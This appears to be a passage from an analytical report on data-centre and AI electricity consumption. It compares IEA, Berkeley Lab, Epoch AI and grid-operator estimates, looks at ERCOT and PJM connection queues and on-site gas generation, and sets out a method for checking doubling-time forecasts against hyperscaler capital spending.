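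Both also report that capacity at 93 AI sites rose tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. That is a doubling every seven months, much faster than the IEA's earlier figure of a tripling in 18 months. The tenfold rise applies to sites built for AI, most of them recent, so they had little capacity at the start of the period. TRT Haber describes it as growth in the world's data-centre capacity, but also puts that capacity at 120 GW. The IEA inferred the 17 GW of capacity from satellite images, and the figure doesn't show how much electricity the sites use.

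### How the IEA models consumption

The IEA uses a method that the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed over two decades. The IEA starts with annual server shipments, mainly as counted by the market-research firm IDC, and checks them against figures from Omdia, SemiAnalysis and others. It then uses assumed server lifetimes to estimate how many servers are in use. Finally, it adds storage, estimated from disk-drive shipments, and network equipment, estimated from the number of servers.

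Next, it calculates average power with the server formula above and multiplies the result by a PUE that depends on the type of data centre and the local climate. For 2025, this gives 352 TWh for IT equipment and 485 TWh for whole facilities, a ratio of 1.38.

The IEA applies US data to the rest of the world for several inputs, including server lifetimes, idle power and utilisation. It divides the world total between countries using IDC's regional data, market revenues, project databases and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. The national figures are therefore less reliable than the world total, particularly for countries where data centres have spread since 2016.

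The growth rate in the IEA's estimate depends mostly on shipments. Average load was 49% in 2023 and 2024 and 48% in 2025, while installed capacity rose from 97 GW in 2024 to 114 GW in 2025. If AI companies began running their chips much harder, the estimate would miss the extra electricity until its utilisation assumptions were revised.

The IEA says that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. This gives the projections only limited support, because the estimate of 2025 growth comes from the same kind of model, with many of the same assumptions.

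### What meters show in Ireland

Ireland's figures are much closer to a direct measurement, because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) adds up metered consumption at data centres every quarter. Data centres there used 7,663 GWh (7.7 TWh) in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity in the country, up from 5% in 2015.

Growth in electricity use by Irish data centres has slowed during the AI boom. Consumption rose by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in both 2024 and 2025, so the doubling time lengthened from 30 months to 88. This is consistent with the IEA's world figure, because Ireland accounts for less than 2% of the world total and most AI chips have gone to the United States. A country can therefore have a very large data-centre industry and experience little of the recent acceleration.

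Even metered data require some judgement. The CSO's source data don't label data centres, so its statisticians search for the names of known operators, read industry reports and check what any customer with very high consumption does. They could miss small data centres inside other companies' buildings.

Consumption usually rises from one quarter to the next, but it was almost flat between the last quarter of 2024 (1,830 GWh) and the first quarter of 2025 (1,821 GWh). Consumption in the first quarter of 2025 was still 10% higher than a year earlier, so comparing it only with the previous quarter would wrongly suggest that growth had stopped.

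### Competing estimates for the United States

The United States has no comparable national count. The EIA (2026), the US government's energy statistics agency, launched three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned to ask each about at least one site.

The EIA's pilot surveys include questions about electricity that data centres generate themselves, according to a letter from the agency's administrator. A meter at the grid connection doesn't record power from a site's own gas turbines. The agency plans a second round in at least three more states and eventually a mandatory national survey. For now, the pilots cover only a fraction of US data centres (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

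All the national figures are currently estimates, and they differ widely. The newest edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) again estimates electricity use starting from equipment shipments. Marshall's article on the report, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (2026), puts data centres' current share of US electricity at roughly 4.5%.

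The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that data centres use 256 TWh, or 6% of the total, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. McCarthy (2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review, gives a figure of nearly 313 TWh for 2025. The table converts between TWh and percentages using a total of about 4,270 TWh, which is implied by the think tank's figures.

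| Estimate | US data centres (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as given by Marshall | about 190 | 4.5% |
| IEA | 224 | 5.2% |
| International Data Center Authority | 256 | 6% |
| Energy Institute | about 313 | 7.3% |

The highest estimate is more than 60% above the lowest. The two lowest aren't independent, because the IEA used the Berkeley method and many of its assumptions about servers. The EIA estimates that servers used about 7% of commercial-sector electricity in 2025, but this doesn't show which of these estimates is most accurate, because it is also a model result, it excludes cooling, and the commercial sector is only part of national demand.

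The global estimates differ just as widely. McCarthy reports that US sites account for nearly 40% of data-centre demand in the Energy Institute's figures, which implies a world total of at least 780 TWh, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh. The Energy Institute's estimate is higher than the IEA's for the United States but much lower for China, at 74 TWh compared with 117 TWh.

These differences affect growth rates less, as long as each rate is calculated from a single series. The IEA and the think tank both put growth in world consumption at 17% in 2025, although their national totals differ. Mixing series can badly distort growth rates. Going from the IEA's 183 TWh for the United States in 2024 to the Energy Institute's 313 TWh in 2025 would show growth of 71% and a doubling time of 15 months, whereas the IEA series alone gives 22% and 41 months.

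### What the companies disclose

Large technology companies publish some electricity figures in their annual reports. Spencer and Singh add up the figures for Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta and get 110 TWh for 2024, 20% more than in 2023. The IEA had to derive Amazon's figure from data on water, so it is an estimate rather than a figure the company reported.

The companies' 20% growth is well above the 12% that the IEA's model gives for hyperscale data centres in 2024. Much of the difference is probably due to hyperscalers renting a lot of space in colocation sites, where modelled consumption grew by 29% that year. Modelled consumption in the two categories combined grew by 19%, close to the companies' 20%.

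AI developers disclose less, and usually only their capacity. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, to 1.9 GW a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, it averaged about 1.1 GW. At loads of 50% to 80%, OpenAI's chips would have used 5–8 TWh, or 1% to 1.6% of the world's data-centre electricity. Even a user that roughly triples its capacity in a year can therefore have only a small effect on the total at first.

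### Why estimates of AI's power range from 10 GW to 30 GW

Published figures for the power required by the world's AI chips in late 2025 differ by a factor of three, and both the lowest and the highest come from Epoch AI. In January 2026, it estimated that the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips required over 10 GW, according to The Decoder. At 700 watts each, 15 million H100s would need 10.5 GW without servers, networking or cooling, so this figure appears to cover only the chips.

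The later estimate of 30 GW includes an overhead factor of 2.5, so the chips alone account for 12 GW. The two estimates are therefore quite close when they cover the same equipment. Most of the remaining difference comes from the number of chips, because the later estimate includes extrapolated sales for the last months of 2025, when the total reached about 20 million H100-equivalents.

The table starts from the 12 GW and changes what the figure covers.

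| Coverage at the end of 2025 | GW |
|---|---|
| Chips alone, at their rated power | 12 |
| Chips, servers and networking (overhead of 1.82) | 22 |
| Whole facilities, with an efficient PUE of 1.14 | 25 |
| Whole facilities, with Epoch AI's combined overhead of 2.5 | 30 |
| The same, without chips sold in the past three months | 25 |
| Average draw of those older chips at 50% load | 13 |

The choice of overhead alone changes the result by 5 GW. Epoch AI took its factor of 2.5 from Nvidia's GB200 systems and applied it to every chip, including older models in different servers. The PUE of 1.14 comes from the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report, which gave it as the average for specialised AI sites in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all US data centres. Many AI chips are in less efficient buildings, so the true figure for whole facilities is probably between 25 and 30 GW.

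Epoch AI counts chips when their designers sell them, so the 30 GW is best read as the power that the world would need to supply if every chip were installed and running at full power at once. Epoch AI leaves out smaller designers such as Cerebras and Intel, but doesn't expect them to change the total much.

The average draw of 13 GW in the last row of the table and the 12 GW for chips alone measure different things, so the first figure does not confirm the second, even though they are close.

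RAND's forecast of 21 GW for 2025 is comparable with the whole-facility figures, because ITU gives it as total power capacity. An older estimate for the United States is harder to reconcile with them. The American Public Power Association reported that EPRI and Epoch AI put US AI capacity at around 5 GW in August 2025. If the United States held 72% of the world's AI chips, its share of the global 30 GW would be about 22 GW at the end of that year, and four months of growth can't explain a fourfold difference. The earlier figure must have covered less equipment or been too low, so a growth rate calculated from the two would mostly reflect a change in method.

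### Why consumption grows more slowly than computing capacity

The growth rate is lower at each step from computing capacity to total electricity use. The periods in the table don't match exactly, and the second row is calculated.

| Quantity | Annual growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Peak power those chips need | about 2.0 | 12 |
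| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 1.17 | 53 |

More efficient chips explain the drop from 2.6 to about 2.0. Spencer and Singh find that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, although the gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing. An improvement of 30% a year reduces 2.6 to 2.0 (2.6 ÷ 1.3). Epoch AI uses 26% a year for its own projections. The IEA's range comes from Epoch AI's hardware data, so the two figures are not independent.

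The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, largely because of better software. This much larger efficiency gain doesn't affect this step. Software that needs fewer calculations per question lets the same chips answer more questions, but it doesn't change how many calculations a chip can do per second or how much power it needs at full speed. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over the past year, and newer uses such as video and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

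The drop from 2.0 to 1.5 is harder to explain. The delay between selling a chip and switching it on slows growth only while it is getting longer. If the delay went from three months to six within a year, growth would fall from a factor of 2.0 to about 1.7. To explain the whole drop, the delay would have to lengthen by five months in one year, which seems too much.

Similarly, chips that always run at partial load, such as half power, use less electricity, but their consumption still doubles when their number doubles. Average load could fall for a while during a building boom, because operators fill new sites gradually, as the IEA notes. If it fell from 60% to 55% in a year when the number of chips doubled, consumption would grow by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.0. In the IEA's data, however, the load of hyperscale sites falls only from 53% to 52%, so the change has little effect on its estimate.

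The mix of equipment in the IEA's category probably explains more of the difference. At 50% load, with peak power doubling each year, the chips that Epoch AI tracks and their supporting equipment would have used about 47 TWh in 2024 and 95 TWh in 2025. The upper estimates for AI-focused data centres are 103 and 155 TWh, which leaves 56 and 60 TWh for everything else at these sites, such as ordinary servers, storage and AI chips from before 2022. If this remainder hardly grew, the sites' total consumption could rise by 50% while the chips' consumption doubled.

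This reconciliation depends on the average load. At 80%, the tracked chips would have used 152 TWh in 2025, which leaves almost nothing for other equipment. Either the average load is well below 80%, or Epoch AI's 30 GW is too high, or the IEA's shipment data omit some recent AI servers. In the last case, the true growth of AI-focused sites would be above 50%.

The final drop, from 1.5 to 1.17, is mostly arithmetic. AI-focused sites used about a quarter of all data-centre electricity in 2024. Growth of 50% in that quarter and about 5.5% in the rest gives:

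**0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5.5% ≈ 17%**

Improvements in cooling and power equipment also lower the total slightly. Electricity used by IT equipment rose by 19% in 2025, but the average PUE fell from 1.41 to 1.38, so consumption by whole facilities rose by 17%. A building's design determines much of its efficiency, so the average PUE falls mainly as new sites open.

If AI-focused data centres had doubled their electricity use in 2025, the total for all data centres worldwide would have grown by only about 29%, so the doubling would be easy to miss in the total. Growth in the total will also speed up even if use keeps growing by 50% a year at AI-focused sites and 5.5% at the rest, because AI-focused sites now have a larger share. At those rates, all data centres would use about 20% more electricity in 2026, compared with a 17% increase in 2025.

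## Forecasts of grid demand and requests for connection

By late July 2026, companies had asked to connect 474 GW of new demand to the Texas grid, more than five times the most power the state has ever used at once. About 90% of this was for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). The large sites the grid operator had already approved drew only about 4 GW in June. Connection requests are among the least reliable figures on the build-out, so grid operators reduce them sharply before using them in a forecast.

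### From requests to expected demand

Grid operators plan a region's power lines and reserves years ahead. They mainly forecast peak demand, the most power the region will need at one time, while energy agencies usually forecast consumption over a year. The *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) starts with a forecast based on the economy and adjusts it for electric vehicles, rooftop solar panels and flexible users such as crypto mines. It then adds the large sites that local utilities report. Some of those customers have signed contracts. For others, a utility executive has signed an "officer letter" stating that the utility expects the project to go ahead.

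Without corrections, the total would be far too high, because developers often apply for the same project in several places and build wherever they can get power soonest. Each utility sees only its own applications, so it can't easily spot the duplicates. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, therefore checks its total against national projections (Mooney, 2026, *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*). Charging developers also helps show which projects are serious. In 2025, Ohio's regulator made large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they book, whether or not they use it. Requests at the utility AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

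Some genuine projects fail or open late. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025-2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) reports that large sites due to open between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average. Of the demand promised for 2024 in officer letters, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

Developers also ask for more power than they use. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) lists Texas data centres approved for 2,805 MW whose highest observed demand was 1,397 MW, or 49.8%. ERCOT uses the same percentage to scale down the demand it expects from new data centres. That percentage may be too low for the long run, because operators fill data centres gradually and some of the listed sites were still new. PJM accounts for gradual filling separately. It assumes that a site will eventually use 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility has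 evidence for another figure, and will take at least 36 months to get there.

The example below applies these rules to 10,000 MW of requests. The amounts of duplicates, contracts and letters are made up, but the other factors come from ERCOT and PJM.

| Step | Assumption | MW remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gross requests | – | 10,000 |
| Remove duplicates | 30% of requests | 7,000 |
| Keep only projects with a contract or officer letter | 1,000 MW of contracts, 2,000 MW of letters | 3,000 |
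| Allow for failed projects | Letters count at 55.4%, contracts in full | 2,108 |
| Allow for oversized requests | 70% of requested capacity | 1,476 |
| Demand one year after the planned opening | 180-day delay, then steady filling over 36 months | about 250 |

About 15% of the requested power eventually becomes demand, and only 2.5% does so within a year of the planned opening. Using ERCOT's 49.8% instead of PJM's 70% would give an eventual peak of 1,050 MW. Combining that lower percentage with a three-year filling period would double-count some of the slow start.

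Small rule changes can also alter a forecast considerably. In April 2025 ERCOT multiplied all new data-centre demand by 49.8%, including demand from projects with contracts. By June, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counted contracted demand in full and applied both discounts to data centres with officer letters. The counted demand of a 100 MW data centre with a contract therefore rose from 49.8 MW to 100 MW in two months, while one with only a letter counted as 27.6 MW under either version.

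### Texas

ERCOT (2026) gave a breakdown of its queue in April 2026:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to connect but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **445.8** | **100%** |

ERCOT could not yet begin reviewing nearly three-quarters of the requests. The operating figure is higher than current use because it adds up the highest demand ever recorded at each site. ERCOT (2026) also adds up each site's peak within a single month, which gave 3,966 MW in June. Both figures include crypto mines and industrial plants as well as AI, since they all go through the same process.

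Growth in ERCOT's large-load queue is a poor guide to growth in electricity use. The queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and therefore doubled about every six and a half months until July 2026. Demand at the approved sites rose by only 2% between March and June 2026, based on a March figure of 3,883 MW in lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides.

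ERCOT's forecasts have nevertheless risen with the queue. In 2025, utilities' figures implied a peak of 218 GW in 2031, according to ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast* (2025). ERCOT discounted those figures, which reduced the increase to 60 GW, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025). That would bring the peak to about 145 GW. A year later, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave a preliminary forecast of 278 GW for 2029 and 368 GW for 2032. Only 111 GW of the 2032 figure came from ERCOT's base forecast, which includes existing large sites, according to Reuters. The other 256 GW or so came from utilities' reports of new large sites.

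That forecast was too high in its first year. Utility Dive reported that it put the 2026 peak at about 112 GW, but the state's record after the summer was only a little over 90 GW. The base forecast for 2026 was 98 GW, so the utilities' reports had added about 14 GW of new demand for a summer only a few months away. At the time, sites approved to connect but not yet operating totalled 3.2 GW.

When ERCOT published the forecast, its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said ERCOT thought it was too high. In June the state's utility commission told ERCOT to use the results of a new joint study, called Batch Zero, as the starting point instead, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT had recommended this, though it had also offered to discount the forecast using the share of earlier projects that had opened on time. Batch Zero assesses sites of 75 MW or more together instead of one by one. It classifies mature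 projects as base load, which will get all the power they requested, and less advanced ones as studied load, which may get only part of it. Other projects have to wait for a later batch.

The provisional results came out in September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives 66.4 GW of base load, 127.9 GW of studied load and 302.2 GW of excluded projects. The three figures add up to more than the 474 GW queue, so they aren't an exact breakdown of it. ERCOT had expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load, but 194 GW did.

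Adding the base load to ERCOT's own 111 GW gives about 178 GW for 2032, less than half of the preliminary forecast. Peak demand would then double about every six years from its 2026 level, instead of every three. If the base-load projects use only half of what they requested, as earlier data centres did, the peak would be about 144 GW. These figures are rough because some base-load sites are already running and so appear in both numbers.

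ERCOT hasn't yet published its own adjusted forecast. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) recommends waiting until the classifications are final. ERCOT's reports to the commission are due by 10 December. Commission staff have proposed a standard contract that would base a customer's minimum bill on its contracted peak demand, so an oversized request would cost the developer money.

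### PJM, North America and Great Britain

PJM has raised its long-term forecast while cutting its near-term one. In its 2026 edition, PJM expects summer peak demand to grow by 3.6% a year to about 222 GW in 2036, Utility Dive reports, compared with 3.1% a year in the previous edition. Power Magazine reports that PJM cut its forecast by 1.6% for 2026, 2.6% for 2028 and 0.8% for 2031. PJM attributes the cuts to updated forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy, and to stricter vetting of large sites.

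That vetting now separates "firm" projects, which have a commitment behind them, from all others. Only firm projects count towards the auction in which PJM buys generating capacity. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) discounts the rest because they are less certain.

PJM also compares its forecasts with connected demand. In July 2025, large sites in the four utility zones with both figures peaked at 8,167 MW, according to data in PJM (2026). That was 8% above the 7,566 MW that PJM had forecast in its 2025 edition. This is better evidence for the method than ERCOT's experience, but it covers only a few months and mostly one area, Dominion's zone in Virginia, which accounted for 68% of the connected demand. PJM expects that share to fall to 36% by 2030, so more of the growth will have to come from places where it has less experience.

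Data centres account for almost all the growth in demand that PJM forecasts. Modo Energy, an analytics firm, calculates that PJM's allowance for large sites rises by 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the rise in total peak demand. If those sites draw about 10 GW in 2026, they would draw about 45 GW in 2031, doubling roughly every 28 months. PJM's total demand would take almost 20 years to double at 3.6% a year.

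In its 2025 assessment, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, forecast that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over ten years, compared with 132 GW in the 2024 edition and 79 GW in the 2023 edition. NERC adds up regional forecasts, so a project with applications in two regions could be counted twice. The totals also include demand from factories, heating and electric vehicles, although data centres account for most of the recent increase.

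| Forecast | Edition | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2021 | Growth of 0.3% a year for ten years |
| PJM | 2025 | Growth of 3.1% a year for ten years |
| PJM | 2026 | Growth of 3.6% a year, to 222 GW in 2036 |
| ERCOT, before discounts | 2025 | 218 GW in 2031 |
| ERCOT, after discounts | 2025 | about 145 GW in 2031 |
| ERCOT, before discounts | 2026 | 368 GW in 2032 |
| NERC | 2023 | 79 GW more in ten years |
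| NERC | 2024 | 132 GW more in ten years |
| NERC | 2025 | 224 GW more in ten years |

The 2021 figure for PJM, from E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*, shows that grid operators can underestimate rapid growth in demand as well as overestimate it.

Great Britain's queue has grown much like Texas's. The energy regulator, Ofgem, found that requests from large users tripled from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 140 data-centre projects accounted for roughly 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW. Existing data centres use only about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, an average of less than 1 GW.

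### National and world projections

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Its 2025 edition had 945 TWh for the same year, so a year of rapidly rising investment barely changed the central projection. Use at AI-focused sites triples over the five years:

**All data centres: 60 × ln 2 ÷ ln (950 ÷ 485) ≈ 62 months**

**AI-focused data centres: 60 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 38 months**

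If electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples in five years, as the IEA projects, it will grow by about 25% a year, half the 50% growth of 2025. If it grew by 50% again in 2026, it would have to grow by an average of 19% a year over the next four years to match the IEA's projection. According to the IEA's satellite data, capacity at AI sites was still rising quickly in September 2026, so the slowdown probably hadn't started by then. If growth continued at 50% a year until 2030, AI-focused sites alone would use more than the 950 TWh that the IEA projects for all data centres.

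The IEA gives several reasons why such rapid growth is unlikely in the next few years. Supplies of energy equipment, advanced chips and memory have tightened since its 2025 report. Planning authorities are struggling with the surge in applications, and local opposition is growing. Construction also depends increasingly on outside finance, so a fall in investors' confidence could slow it.

These are good reasons to discount the project pipeline, but they don't show that growth must fall to 25%. Most of the same bottlenecks existed in 2025, when AI-focused use grew by 50%. The IEA itself thinks investment in removing them could raise demand after 2030.

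Projections for the United States vary more. In its 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The low end implies a doubling time of 68 months and the high end 35 months. According to Marshall, the laboratory said in its 2026 report that consumption could double by 2030. Doubling from about 190 TWh today would bring consumption to roughly 380 TWh, close to the low end of the laboratory's earlier range for 2028.

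The earlier forecast from EPRI and Epoch AI, of more than 50 GW of US AI capacity by 2030, implies a similar increase. An extra 45 GW running at an average load of 50% would use about 197 TWh a year. RAND's exponential forecast is for 327 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2030. At the same load, these would use about 1,430 TWh a year, three times what the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use.

### On-site generation

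Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks have started land clearing or construction.

On-site plants need spare capacity because generators break down and the load from AI servers varies. The IEA finds that developers must build 30% to 70% more generation than they expect to use. The 15–27 GW of plants would therefore meet about 9–21 GW of demand. If the load averaged 70% of that level, the plants would generate 54–127 TWh a year, or 6% to 13% of the electricity the IEA projects all data centres will use in 2030.

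Grid figures can omit the electricity used by data centres with no grid connection. In Texas, such sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). The IEA's world estimate starts from the number of servers, so it should include these sites.

Grid data omit electricity generated on site, so they can noticeably understate growth in data-centre consumption. Suppose total consumption rises from 485 to 950 TWh by 2030, and the share supplied by on-site plants rises from almost zero to 10%. An analyst using only grid data would see a rise to 855 TWh and calculate a doubling time of 73 months instead of 62.

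Adding on-site generation to the queue would instead overcount demand, because many of these projects also want a grid connection. For example, BIC Magazine's *NRG's 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT's batch zero process* (2026) reports that the power company NRG plans a 1.2 GW gas plant to support a Texas data centre, and that ERCOT has provisionally placed the project in Batch Zero. ERCOT also lets sites connect if they agree to cut their demand when local power lines are overloaded. Such a site could use a lot of electricity over a year while adding little to demand when the grid is most strained.

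On-site gas may not speed up the build-out as much as developers hope. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA thinks a grid connection is still the preferred option for most data centres.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1998 a US Commerce Department report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, repeated an industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T found from network data that traffic was only about doubling each year. Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating that rate after growth had slowed. Forecasters could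 make the same mistake if they assume that the 2023 surge in AI chip sales will continue at the same rate.

Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* in 1999 that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They assumed that a typical computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked this against measurements of real equipment and found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. More than 25 years later, most estimates put data centres at 4.5% to 7% of US electricity, far below half, although Huber and Mills also counted home and office computers.

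In the 2010s, data centres' electricity use grew much more slowly than their computing, so forecasts that assumed the two would grow in line were wrong. Eric Masanet and colleagues showed in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the number of compute instances, roughly the separate jobs that servers run, rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 TWh. Servers became more efficient, operators ran more jobs on each one, and work moved from small server rooms to large sites with better cooling.

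This pattern has ended because computing capacity is now growing much faster than efficiency. Between 2010 and 2018, computing grew by about 26% a year and the work done per unit of energy improved by about 25% a year, so the two almost cancelled out. AI chips' performance per watt has recently improved by 30% to 40% a year, but their total computing capacity has been growing by 160% a year. The earlier figure for computing growth counts compute instances, which aren't a fixed number of calculations, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. Average PUE is already down to 1.38, so even perfect cooling and power equipment would save only 28% of the electricity.

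The IEA's more recent projections have been closer. In January 2024 it projected that data centres and cryptocurrencies would together use 620–1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central case of just over 800 TWh. News reports often quoted the top of the range. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 160 TWh of the central case, leaving roughly 640 TWh for data centres. If data-centre consumption grows by 17% to 20% in 2026, it will reach 567–582 TWh, which would make the central case for data centres 10% to 13% too high.

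Most of that error came from the starting level, and the growth rate was about right. The IEA's central case had data centres' electricity consumption growing by about 16% a year from 350 TWh in 2022, which implied about 407 TWh in 2023. The IEA now estimates that they used 360 TWh that year. Consumption grew by 16% and 17% in the following two years.

Estimates of today's consumption are much less likely to contain an error as large as the one in *Forbes*, because researchers know how much power AI chips need and can estimate how many chips companies have bought. The main uncertainty is the average load, which could change the result by a factor of about 1.6. Forecasts for 2030 depend on chips and buildings that don't exist yet, and some also rely on requests for grid connection, which are far less reliable. In Texas, the queue of requests is more than 100 times as large as the demand from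 the sites that ERCOT has approved.

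## Testing a doubling forecast against reported figures

If capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had doubled every year since 2024, it would reach about $1,000 billion in 2026. Actual spending is on course for about $730 billion. An analyst could call that forecast a failure or a near miss, so it helps to decide what counts as a failure before looking at the result.

### A procedure

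1. Match the quantity. Electricity use by all data centres rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Almost any forecast of AI power would look far too high against that figure, because most of the electricity went to other work. Units matter as well. A forecast in H100-equivalents should be compared with the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, not the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity.

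2. Fix the base and the window. In August 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, reported that there were about 20 million AI chips "today" and that a doubling every nine months would bring the total to about 200 million by the end of 2028. But 20 million was Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. Starting from that date, the same growth rate gives 320 million.

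3. Use one definition throughout. Counting only AWS in 2024 but all of Amazon in 2026 would give the four companies a capex doubling time of 14 months. Using either definition in both years gives 15 or 16.

4. Remove price changes if the forecast concerns volume. Dollars are the right measure for a forecast of spending, but higher memory prices don't add any chips or buildings.

5. Compare on a logarithmic scale, where constant growth is a straight line. In dollars, the gap between capex and an annual doubling from 2024 triples from $86 billion in 2025 to $274 billion in 2026. On a logarithmic scale it grows by only 70%.

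6. Decide in advance what counts as "roughly annual". One workable range is 0.8 to 1.2 doublings a year, which means doubling every 10 to 15 months, or growth of 74% to 130%. Without a fixed range, an analyst can accept or reject a result of 15 or 16 months at will.

### How far behind is capital spending?

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage shortfall, because it takes account of how fast the forecast was rising:

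**Lag = forecast's doubling time × log₂(forecast ÷ actual)**

For the four companies' capex in 2026:

**12 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 730) ≈ 5.4 months**

The companies therefore reached $730 billion about five months later than the forecast did. A negative lag would mean the actual figure is ahead of the forecast. At its actual growth rate, spending would take about seven months to rise from $730 billion to $1,000 billion, and the forecast would have moved further ahead by then, so the lag doesn't measure the time needed to catch up.

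The table shows the same calculation for other series and starting years. In the first three rows, the figures for 2024 and earlier come from Platformonomics, and the 2023 value is calculated from its growth rates. The last two rows use Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a single annual series whose 2026 figure is the analysts' consensus.

| Series | Base ($ billion) | 2026 at annual doubling | 2026 expected | Lag (months) | Actual doubling time (months) |
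|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies | 251 in 2024 | 1,004 | 730 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Four companies, AWS only from Amazon | 221 in 2024 | 884 | 666 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Four companies, AWS only from Amazon | 128 in 2023 | 1,024 | 666 | 7.4 | 15.1 |
| Vanguard | 241 in 2024 | 964 | 777 | 3.7 | 14.2 |
| Vanguard | 154 in 2023 | 1,232 | 777 | 8.0 | 15.4 |

The choice of starting year hardly changes the doubling time, but it does change the lag. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year, it falls almost three months further behind a forecast of annual doubling with each year that passes. A lag therefore means little without its base year, and two lags are comparable only if they cover periods of the same length.

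Most of these doubling times are just outside the 10-to-15-month range. Epoch AI's fitted trend for five companies gives a doubling time of 14 to 16 months, which overlaps the top of that range. Capex has come close to doubling annually, but it has probably grown a little too slowly to fall within the 10-to-15-month range.

Spending is further behind the forecast when adjusted for price rises. If these account for about $96 billion of the $730 billion, as Microsoft's figures suggest, spending at 2025 prices would be about $634 billion. The lag from 2024 would then be 8 months and the doubling time 18 months. This adjustment covers only the price rises of 2026.

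### Choosing a growth rate

Different methods can give very different growth rates for the same data. The table shows the rates that four methods give for Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of performance per dollar. The endpoint figure is calculated from the first and last quarters.

| Method | Period | Growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Year on year | 2023 to 2024 | 23% |
| Year on year | 2024 to 2025 | 91% |
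| Endpoints | First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 40% a year |
| Fitted line | The same 12 quarters | 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%) |

A year-on-year change is best for measuring recent growth. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier also avoids seasonal effects, but one unusual quarter can distort the result. Calculating growth from only the first and last values is the only option when there are just two reliable figures, as with OpenAI's computing fleet. This method leaves out any values in between, so an unusual first or last value strongly affects the result.

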